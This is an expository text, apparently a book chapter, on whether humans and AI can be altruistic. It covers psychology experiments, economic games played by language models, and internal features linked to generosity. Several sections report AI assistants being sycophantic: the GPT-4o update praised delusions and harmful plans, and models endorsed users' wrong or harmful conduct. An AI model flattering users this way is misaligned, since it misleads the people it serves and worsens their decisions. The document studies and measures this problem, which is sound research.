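On the other view, the answer depends on what the man takes his duty to be. Suppose the neighbour's daughter starts doing the shopping. If his ultimate aim is to keep his rule, he will still bring groceries on Friday, even though the neighbour no longer needs them. His motive is then neither selfish nor altruistic. Batson calls it principlism and knew of no clear evidence on whether people ever have it. If the neighbour's need was his reason, he will stop shopping and may notice that she needs other help, such as changing a light bulb.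 It would be strange to deny that this man aims at her good just because he feels no emotional arousal.

This case counts against Currie's account of motivation. Emotions motivate people, but that doesn't show that only emotions can motivate. She also cites ChatGPT's statement that it doesn't act out of love, but this is poor evidence because training shapes what a chatbot says about itself.

The case is a weaker objection to Véliz, who can reply that the man has been hungry and lonely himself and so knows what he is sparing his neighbour. People born unable to feel pain are a better counterexample, since they can still want to spare others from it. But they have other unpleasant feelings to reason from, and a machine might have none. An altruistic motive therefore doesn't require a feeling at the time of acting. An experiment like Batson's can't settle whether it requires a capacity to feel,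 which is still an open question, because the experiment tests only the helper's goal.

### The method in general form

The same approach can be used on any helper whose circumstances an experimenter controls. It involves changing one feature of the situation at a time:

| What the experimenter changes | If the helper aims at the other's good | If something else explains the help |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: make helping more expensive | Some help continues, especially when the need is great | Help given only because it was free stops |
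| Need: remove it but keep the usual cues | Help stops | A habit or a response to the cues continues |
| Escape: let the helper get away from the other's distress | Help continues | Help given for relief stops |
| Observation: keep the choice secret | Help continues | Help given for reputation stops |
| Private reward: provide the good mood or other benefit anyway | Help continues | Help given for that benefit stops |

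Experimenters have to make the changes separately because one can mask the effect of another. A secret request, for example, may also be easier to walk away from. But because of Cialdini and colleagues' objection, they should also combine the changes. Five features with two settings each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testing 11 people in each, as in the experiment with Elaine, would take 352 participants, which helps explain why psychologists have usually varied only one or two features at once.

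The table covers rewards the helper can expect now, not those that shaped the helper in the past. The philosophers Piccinini and Schulz argue that someone who came to care about others because caring brought rewards may now care about them for their own sake. They call this "non-classical" altruism. Likewise, for an AI assistant trained on human approval, approval is a rival motive only if the assistant still helps in order to get it.

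## Assistants trained on human approval

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are helpful partly because they were trained on people's opinions of their answers. People usually approve of the answer that helps them most, so an assistant that has learned to please usually behaves like one that has learned to help. The two behave differently when the most helpful answer isn't the one the user wants to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that told users what they wanted to hear in such cases.

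### From comparisons to rewards

A developer starts with a model that can continue text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, which people or other models have written. Preference training then has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a number, called its reward.
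3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because one that drifts too far can end up producing odd answers that the reward model overrates.

In the second step, the reward model turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

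P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

This is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for A gives 0.88.

In an example from The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate. Suppose a reward model gives GPT-4o's flattering answer 1.2 and the candid human answer 1.0. From the difference of 0.2, it predicts that 55 per cent of raters will prefer the flattering answer. If a rater picks the candid one, the penalty is −ln 0.45, or 0.80, and training moves the two rewards closer together.

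The third step looks for the assistant with the highest average value of

*r* − β ln(*p*_new / *p*_start)

where *p*_new is the probability that the assistant now gives an answer, *p*_start is the probability before preference training, and β sets the price of drifting. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the two answers about the rubbish were equally probable at the start and β is 1, the assistant will choose the flattering one 55 per cent of the time, just as the raters do. If β is 0.1, it will choose it 88 per cent of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the assistant.

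The reward model has no information about how the user fared afterwards. For many requests this hardly matters, since someone who wants a spreadsheet formula will pick the one that works. It matters when the user can't check the answer, when the harm comes later, or when the user wants to be told they were right. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with, praises or validates users more than the facts warrant. In the park example, the candid answer earns the assistant less reward during training than the flattering one, so only the candid answer could count as altruistic behaviour.

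### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT then praised almost any idea users had, including delusions and destructive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

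The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI already used several reward signals, including whether answers were correct and whether they followed its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

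A small change in weighting can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 1.0 higher. If the ratings have half the weight of the main signal, the candid answer leads by 0.1 overall. If they have 0.7 times the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

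OpenAI's tests before the release looked good. But none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy, and the company did not ask its hands-on testers to look for it, though some reported that the model felt "slightly off". Users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it. The trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These mostly measure approval, so they were unlikely to reveal that the model had become too good at winning it.

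OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement reports an experiment that removes only the new reward, so the explanation is an informed judgement. The model's standing instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted them before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain the flattery. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the Model Spec has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore written down the right principle before training the model on a mixture of rewards that worked against it.

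### How often assistants take the user's side

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, has led the main studies of what her group calls social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's conduct or self-image and not just a factual claim. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), her group gave eight models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged that the poster was in the wrong, the models cleared the poster in 42 per cent of cases on average, with a range from 18 to 65 per cent.

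*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on three sets of requests. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's past or planned actions in 39 per cent of cases, and models did so 48 percentage points more often. On 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49 per cent more often than people do, appears to be the average of these three gaps in percentage points.

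The responses to ordinary requests are the best evidence that assistants favour the user. The forum result is harder to interpret because the researchers chose only posts in which people had condemned the writer, and a model that answered at random would also clear about half of those writers.

### Effects on users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight turns. The table shows how people with an endorsing model differed from those with a critical one:

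| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement. Neither a warmer style nor being told that the reply came from a machine changed these judgements. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effect. Participants still rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. If developers trained assistants on those ratings, they would reward replies that made people less willing to apologise.

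*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that nobody in these experiments made up their mind without AI, so the difference may have arisen because criticism made people more conciliatory rather than because endorsement made them less so. In the live chats, the experimenters also couldn't know who had been at fault, and someone who was in the right may have had little to repair.

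Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without AI. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. The assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who used the assistant ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone, apparently because they also learned useful information from it. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less but didn't drive them apart, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

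That last finding doesn't necessarily contradict the ratings in Cheng's experiments, because the participants were given different choices. Cheng's participants saw their own conduct either endorsed or disapproved of, while these participants saw either moderate or heavy agreement about mostly impersonal decisions. People may like being told they were right and still dislike obvious flattery, so the evidence doesn't show that approval always rewards more sycophancy.

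### Measurements on newer models

A model that clears everyone of blame could be lenient rather than partial to the user. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used a test from *ELEPHANT* that comes closer to measuring partiality by presenting the same conflict from each side. In one pair, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to be angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The model has to say whether the person asking is at fault, and it counts as sycophantic if it clears both.

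DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs through the API and in 43.0 per cent through the public app. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app than through the API. Random answers would clear both sides only a quarter of the time. The test has a weakness, because it allowed only two verdicts and a model would also clear both sides if it judged neither to be at fault.

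Klem and Peters combined this measure with three others: validating the user's feelings, softening criticism and accepting the user's account of the situation.

| Model | Sycophantic in the public app | Sycophantic through the programmers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

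These rates overstate the problem somewhat, since softening a criticism is often just polite. They also show that the rate depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself. Most studies of sycophancy test models through the API rather than the apps that most of the public uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models than the ones in this table.

Figures from real conversations are lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't. The classifier was itself a Claude model and may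 have missed cases that a person would have caught.

Anthropic then generated practice conversations about relationships in which users pushed back. Claude wrote two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often on relationships as the previous model, and it improved on other subjects too. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that this training caused the improvement. The method still compares answers, as ordinary preference training does, and differs only in using a grader that has no personal reason to prefer an answer that blames the user's partner.

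It is unclear whether models in general are becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no trend over time. The Russian news article *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More* (Vladimir Gubailovsky, 2026) describes a Stanford study that repeated tests of 50 known quirks on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had almost disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown. The studies used different requests, which could explain why their results differ.

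### Whether preference training is the cause

The raters' choices have a small bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human comparisons. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59 per cent of the time in two of the collections and 52 per cent in the third. Much of this was harmless, because the user was often right. On moral claims that were wrong, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in a collection of votes from an open website, but favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values. The behaviour that approval rewards therefore depends a good deal on whom the developer asks, and how.

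Sycophancy is often a strong habit before preference training starts, so it doesn't have to grow from a preference of 59 per cent, although by the earlier formula it could. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. On social sycophancy, OLMo 3 scored 52.9 per cent after learning to continue text, 83.9 per cent after fine-tuning on example answers and 87.9 per cent after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

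Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from 741 saved versions of open models across 30 lineages, where a lineage is the training path to one released model. They wrote a first verdict for the model on a moral question, had the user disagree, and measured how often the model then abandoned the verdict. One question concerned a person who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Hermes-3 abandoned its verdict 12 per cent of the time after a neutral remark and 94 per cent of the time after the user stated the opposite opinion. In most lineages, models gave way like this before the later stages of training began, and those stages mainly determined which questions they gave way on.

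These findings are evidence against the simple account that raters teach an otherwise candid model to flatter. Human approval could still play a role, because developers choose the example answers for fine-tuning, and some of those answers come from existing assistants that had preference training themselves. The tested models are also fairly small and open, and none of them had a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The GPT-4o update remains the best evidence that a change in rewards can make a widely used assistant flatter users much more within a single release.

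### Separating pleasing from helping

Ordinary requests can't reveal which of the two an assistant has learned, for the same reason that a score on familiar sums couldn't distinguish a table from a rule. The useful requests are those where the pleasing answer and the beneficial one differ. Suppose users describe a plan that is either sound or unsound, and make it clear whether they hope for agreement or for criticism:

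| Plan | User hopes for | Assistant that pleases | Assistant that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Agreement | Agrees | Agrees |
| Sound | Criticism | Criticises | Agrees |
| Unsound | Agreement | Agrees | Criticises |
| Unsound | Criticism | Criticises | Criticises |

The assistants differ only in the two middle rows. The test also needs the sound plans, because otherwise an assistant that objected to everything would pass. This applies Batson's method of separating motives to a helper whose likely rival motive is gaining approval.

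Bhattacharjee and colleagues came close to this design. They wrote 3,298 messages, recorded whether the claim in each one was valid, and counted agreement as a fault only where the claim called for correction. They then placed a profile of the user before the same messages. Across 14 models, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Only the information about the user had changed, so the models were to some extent fitting their answers to the user.

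An assistant can fail this test without pursuing approval. After training, a thumbs-up normally changes nothing in the model during the conversation, and agreement may just be a habit that earned reward in training. An experimenter could check by having the user promise a top rating whatever the answer. If the assistant became more candid, it had been seeking the rating, and if it went on agreeing, habit would be the better explanation. Passing is also ambiguous, because an assistant whose grader rewards candour may be trying to please the grader. An experimenter could check this by looking at cases where the grader's preferences conflict with the user's good.

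### Children also learn from praise

A natural objection is that people also learn kindness through approval. Parents praise a child for sharing, and nobody concludes that the adult shares only for praise. The objection is right about origins, since by Piccinini and Schulz's argument, training an assistant on approval does not prove that it aims at approval.

But the comparison leaves out who gives the approval. When a girl gives her brother half a biscuit, the praise comes from a parent, who wants the brother to be fed and wouldn't praise her for giving him a compliment instead. The girl also sees her brother's reaction, remembers being hungry herself, and has to live with him afterwards. In the GPT-4o update, the users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were the ones receiving the help, and they often rated a response before they could know whether it had done them any good. A child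 raised on approval from the people she was helping would probably learn to flatter them too.

So the origin of a disposition tells us less about whether it is altruistic than how it affects behaviour when winning praise and helping someone require different actions. Many adults choose to help, at least sometimes. They tell a friend that the business plan won't work and accept an unpleasant evening. The assistants in these studies do this inconsistently. Some of their failures may be mistakes about what is good for the user, since people who care about a friend also offer comfort when they should have objected. Such mistakes don't explain why an assistant changes its verdict when the only new information is who is asking.

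## Language models dividing money

Economists measure generosity by giving people money and seeing how much they give away, and since 2023 researchers have run the same experiments on language models. The models often give away more than people do, but they have no money of their own, so it's less clear that they lose anything by doing so.

### The Dictator Game

In the Dictator Game, one player receives a sum of money, such as $10, and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. The stranger has no say and can't reward or punish the choice. A player who cared only about money would keep all of it, so economists commonly use the size of the gift as a measure of altruism. Yamamoto and Hashimoto's experiment, in which students divided ¥500 with a stranger, was a version of this game.

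People give about 28 per cent of the money on average, according to Christoph Engel's analysis of 616 experiments. Few people give exactly that share. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2023) uses the full distribution of giving from 41 experiments. In those experiments, 35 per cent of people gave nothing, 26 per cent gave half and 8.5 per cent gave everything.

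The Dictator Game's advantage is that the recipient can't reject the offer, so the dictator has no strategic reason to give. In the related Ultimatum Game, the recipient can reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing. People offer around 40 per cent in that game, partly because they fear rejection.

But a gift still doesn't show why the giver made it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models on tasks from psychology and economics, notes that researchers attribute gifts to altruism, a norm of fairness or concern for self-image. Evidence is also mixed on whether the game predicts how people behave elsewhere. *Gender differences in dictator giving* cites studies that link larger gifts to charitable donations and willingness to help with a task, but *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) cites one that found no link with real-life behaviour.

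How much people give also depends on their options and how those options are described. Capraro and colleagues collected eight experiments in which players could also take money from the stranger. The average gift was about −17 per cent, meaning that people took more than they gave. In six other experiments, players could only give everything or nothing, and the instructions differed only in a verb. When the instructions called giving everything "boosting" the other player, 5 per cent did it, compared with 29 per cent when they called giving nothing "stealing". The verb doesn't change how much money the stranger gets from each choice, so a player who cared only about the stranger's good would ignore it.

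### How much models give

Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich ran one of the first Dictator Games with language models and reported it in January 2023. They used OpenAI's models and set the stakes in usage tokens, the units that customers buy to run a model. Before the game, each model chose a payoff for itself with no other player involved, and only the most advanced model usually chose the largest. Giving is weak evidence of altruism if the model doesn't otherwise prefer a larger payoff. The same model also gave the most in the game, at about the rate people give to one another. It gave more to other AI agents than to the experimenter or to an anonymous charity.

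Later models have mostly split the money equally. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the game, each repeated ten times. The models typically gave half, and when they didn't, they usually gave more. Only a small Qwen model leaned noticeably towards keeping the money.

Some models' gifts changed for odd reasons. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a larger share when there was more money to divide, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. It was also far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. When the researchers replaced the short default instructions with the long ones that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot, several other companies' models became more generous.

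In 2026, researchers varied the stakes and the recipient more systematically. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models make offers in the Ultimatum Game with $10 to $10,000 at stake. They told the model either that the money was its own or that it was advising a person, and that the other player was either a person or another AI. Their statistical fit gives these average offers for a stake of $10:

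| Situation | DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model plays for itself against an AI | 37% | 7% | 102% |
| Model plays for itself against a person | 57% | 18% | 80% |
| Model advises a person playing against an AI | 17% | 1% | 10% |
| Model advises a person playing against a person | 53% | 3% | 25% |

The 102 per cent is a side effect of fitting a simple formula to the data. In practice, Llama offered another AI the whole sum but advised a person in the same position to offer about a tenth. Four models offered a smaller share when the stakes were larger. With each tenfold increase in the stakes, the share offered by the smaller Llama model fell by about 13 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 5, while Gemma's rose by 6 and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed.

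*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared the two games by giving ten models stakes from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees and asking each model 150 times in every condition. DeepSeek-R1 gave the stranger almost nothing in the Dictator Game and often offered a single rupee in the Ultimatum Game. Most of the other models offered more than people had in an earlier experiment with the same instructions.

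Only five of the ten models offered a larger share when the other player could reject it. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, offered less. A selfish player would raise a low offer to avoid rejection, and an altruistic one would have no reason to lower it, because rejection leaves the other player with nothing. The instructions may explain part of the result, since they come from an experiment that worded them to draw low offers, but these five models' offers were still not a sensible response to what would happen to either player.

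The models also tended to offer less when the researchers told them they already had 493 rupees. People in the original experiment showed no clear effect of this kind. One might even expect a richer giver to offer more, because the same gift is a smaller sacrifice.

Models have continued to differ from one another as they have improved. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 frontier models from seven developers on 38 games and found that they converged on rational play in competition but diverged in how they cooperated. Because of these differences, no single figure describes how generous language models are.

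The wording effects alone don't show that models lack altruistic motives, because people also change their gifts when a verb changes, and some of them presumably care about the stranger. *Sparks of Rationality* found that inducing sadness raised giving in models that reason before they answer, as it does in people. Llama's behaviour in the table is harder to reconcile with a stable aim, because it offered another AI all the money but recommended a tenth.

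### What a cost is to a language model

A language model given the prompt "you have $10" has no real money, so unlike a person, it loses nothing it could have spent later, however much it gives away. Its gift may therefore lack the cost that altruistic behaviour requires.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares the problem with one in economics. Economists sometimes ask people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as cleaner water in a river. They can test this method by comparing people's answers with real payments. Researchers can't make that comparison for a language model, because "the model never pays", but they can test whether its answers change as theory predicts, for example whether it chooses less of something as the price rises. Polachek and colleagues' comparison of the two games is a test of this kind, and half the models failed it.

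Some direct evidence suggests that promises of money don't motivate models. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. Promising the models money had no detectable effect on their performance. But a model that already answers as well as it can has no extra effort to give, so the result doesn't prove that models are indifferent to money.

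Usage tokens are a better stake because they can be exchanged for something a model needs to run. But more running time is only valuable to a system that has something left to do with it. The foraging robots' points affected which weights passed to the next generation, but in most Dictator Games with language models, the amount the model keeps has no further effect.

An experimenter could make helping require a sacrifice by giving an agent a task and a limited supply of tokens for completing it. Suppose the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time with 10,000 tokens and 50 per cent with 7,000. If it has 10,000 and gives 3,000 to another agent that has run short, its own chance of success falls by 30 percentage points. The experimenter would have to measure those success rates beforehand and check that the agent keeps its tokens when no other agent needs them.

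Without stakes of this kind, an equal split is best described as a prosocial answer to a hypothetical question. Einwiller and colleagues list the absence of self-interest among the possible explanations for their results, along with biases from training and a tendency to treat fairness as the safe answer. A model with no use for money has no selfish motive, so its generosity isn't evidence that concern for others overcame one.

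### Self-ratings and choices

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) examines whether 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, are as altruistic as they rate themselves. In a pilot that offered a selfish option, a generous one and a balanced one, every model chose the balanced option every time, so Andric removed it from the main study.

Models then answered A or B in 17 scenarios, each repeated three times. In one, a friend has $100 and can keep it all or donate it all. In another, the choice is between relaxing on a free Saturday and helping a neighbour move. In a third, it is between waiting for help and swimming out to a drowning stranger. On average, models chose the option that benefited others 65.6 per cent of the time, from 48 per cent for Mistral Nemo to 85 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

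Each model also rated itself on 15 statements about altruism, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.65. Andric converted this to a percentage with the formula

(rating − 1) / 6

which gives 4.65/6, or 77.5 per cent. He concludes that models overestimate their own altruism by about 12 percentage points and calls this a "virtue signaling gap". Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89 per cent and generous choices in 56 per cent of cases.

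Subtracting one percentage from the other isn't meaningful, because one is a share of choices and the other is a position on a scale of agreement. A person who rates their helpfulness at 6 out of 7 isn't predicting that they will make the generous choice in 83 per cent of dilemmas. The share of generous choices also depends on which dilemmas the researcher writes. If the friend had to donate $5 instead of $100, models would probably choose the donation more often, and the gap could disappear without any change in the self-ratings.

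A fairer test would have each model predict its own choices in the same 17 scenarios, so that the predicted and actual shares covered the same choices. Andric recommends this kind of matched prediction for future evaluations.

The correlation between the measures is more informative than the gap because it doesn't depend on a common scale. Models that rated themselves higher made somewhat more generous choices, with a correlation of 0.36. But with only 24 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.66, which is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The link is better established in people. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* pooled 22 studies and found that people who reported helping more also gave more in the Dictator Game.

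Another problem is that the instructions told the model it was advising a friend. Andric chose this wording to discourage evasive answers, and he acknowledges that the test therefore measures the model's recommendations rather than its own choices. If the model tells the friend to keep the $100, the money goes to the person it is supposed to be helping, so the answer Andric scored as selfish could come from concern for the friend. Advising a friend to swim out to a drowning stranger could also get both of them killed.

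Araujo and Uhlig's results show how much this wording can matter. The larger Llama model's offer at the lowest stake, averaged over the other player's identity, fell from about 92 per cent when it played for itself to 20 per cent when it advised a person. Their game was different, and a good adviser has reason to recommend keeping some of the money, so the result doesn't show how Andric's models would have chosen for themselves. But it does show that we can't assume a model's advice matches its own choices.

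Andric also had models sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "other-interest" and "self-interest". His score adds the share of positive words that a model assigned to others to the share of negative words that it assigned to the self, then subtracts 1. The average score was 0.87, which a model would get by sorting 95 per cent of the positive words and 92 per cent of the negative words that way. The score did not reliably predict the models' choices, with a correlation of 0.22. A model needs only a good vocabulary to sort "greedy" under self-interest, so this result isn't surprising. Models in the study of Potemkin understanding also often failed to apply definitions that they had given correctly.

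### Features that change how much a model gives

Self-ratings and choices don't show how a model comes to give money away. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and intervened on it, as researchers had done with Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

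They first needed a way to take the activity apart. The model processes text in 32 layers, and in each layer its activity at a token is a list of 4,096 numbers. A single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one isn't very informative. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the whole list as a sum of a few standard patterns, called features:

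*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *h* is the list of numbers, each *d* is the fixed pattern of one feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is. The autoencoder is called "sparse" because it has to reconstruct the list accurately with only a few features active at once. This constraint tends to produce features that each correspond to something recognisable. Anthropic used the same technique to find the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders for Llama have 64 features for every number in the list, or about 262,000 in each layer.

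Zhang and colleagues then looked for the features that distinguish generous from selfish behaviour:

1. They gave the model two sets of instructions for dividing $100 that differed in one word. One told it that it was "a generous decision maker" and the other that it was "a selfish decision maker".
2. They subtracted the activity under the selfish instructions from the activity under the generous ones, and scored each feature by how closely its pattern matched the difference.
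3. They did the same with eight more pairs that changed the sum or the wording, such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", and kept only features that ranked highly in every pair and always pointed the same way.
4. They selected the 2,048 features with the highest average scores, about 0.024 per cent of the total.

The score in the second step is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products. If each list had only two numbers, a difference of (3, 1) and a feature pattern of (0.6, 0.8) would give a score of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A negative score would mean the feature was associated with selfishness.

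The researchers also calculated gifts from the model's probabilities instead of from a single answer. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to writing "50", 0.2 to "40" and 0.1 to "0", and its other likely tokens aren't valid amounts, the average gift is (0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 0)/0.9, or about $42. By this measure, the model gave 49.1 per cent under the generous instructions, 46.4 per cent under neutral ones and 22.1 per cent under the selfish ones.

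On average, the word "generous" raised the gift by less than 3 points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24. The features therefore mostly separate the model's ordinary behaviour from a selfish role, and it is misleading to say they make an otherwise selfish model kind.

### Exchanging the features' activity

To find out what the features do, Zhang and colleagues sorted them by the other tasks in which they were active. Some tasks called for quick judgements, such as whether a film review was positive, and others called for reasoning in several steps, such as arithmetic word problems. A feature active on 40 of the 90 reasoning questions and 10 of the 90 quick ones would score (40 − 10)/(40 + 10) = 0.6. The researchers called the top third of the features they could score "System 2" and the bottom third "System 1", after psychologists' terms for deliberate and automatic thinking. They add that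 the names describe only when the features are active and don't imply that the model thinks in two ways as people do.

They then exchanged the features' activity between conditions. The model read the generous instructions, but the researchers set the chosen features to the values they had recorded under the selfish instructions. Everything else stayed the same, including the text and the model's weights. These were the results:

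| Features set to their "selfish" values | Fall in average gift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 328 features tied to reasoning tasks | 10.3 |
| 327 features tied to quick judgements | 1.0 |
| Random features from the remainder, equal in number | 0.6 |

Exchanging features in the opposite direction, from generous to selfish, raised gifts in a similar pattern. The comparison with random features matters because almost any disturbance to a network can change its output. The random features had also been selected for the generous–selfish contrast, yet changing them made almost no difference, so a feature's correlation with the roles was not enough to make it a cause of the gift.

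The fall of 10.3 points is a little over a third of the 27-point gap between the two roles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness may be linked more closely to deliberation than to automatic responses, as in some theories of human altruism. Alternatively, some of the reasoning features that set this group apart may just help the model choose a number. Arithmetic problems and the Dictator Game both require it to write one, and most of these features lie in layers 21 to 26, fairly close to the output.

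The words that the features promote give this explanation some support. The researchers listed the ten output tokens that each feature made more probable and matched them against a dictionary. One reasoning feature promoted "split" and "50", and another promoted "zero" and "0". Exchanging features that promoted words of this kind changed the gifts considerably, while exchanging those that promoted emotion words, such as "sad" and "happy", had little effect. The dictionary is crude, since it counts any feature that promotes "low" or "all" as self-interested. Still, these results show no sign that the model's gifts depended on anything like sympathy for the recipient.

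### The same features in other games

A feature that only helped the model write "50" in one game would not be very interesting. To test for something more general, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 reasoning and quick-judgement features into a single direction in each layer, *f*, and added it to the model's activity:

new activity = *h* + α*f*

A positive α moves the model towards its state under the generous instructions, and a negative α moves it towards its state under the selfish ones. The instructions were now neutral and gave the model no role to play. In the Dictator Game, positive values moved gifts towards an equal split and negative values towards zero.

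The researchers then used the same directions, without adjusting them, in other games. In the Trust Game, a player with $100 chooses how much to send to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount, and the partner may return some of it. The model sent 16.4 per cent of its money without the intervention, 43.2 per cent with α = 1 and 2.8 per cent with α = −1. After tripling, the partner would receive about $49, $130 and $8.

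Contributions also rose and fell as expected in the Public Goods Game. In this game, each of four players can keep their money or put it into a shared account, and every player then receives an amount equal to half the account's total. A player who contributes $1 gets back only 50 cents, but the group gets $2.

This is good evidence that the model's answers in several games have a shared internal cause. The researchers didn't adjust the directions for the Trust Game, and the model wasn't pretending to be generous when they added them. Behaviour alone could not have shown a shared cause, because a model that had learned a separate response for each well-known game could behave the same way.

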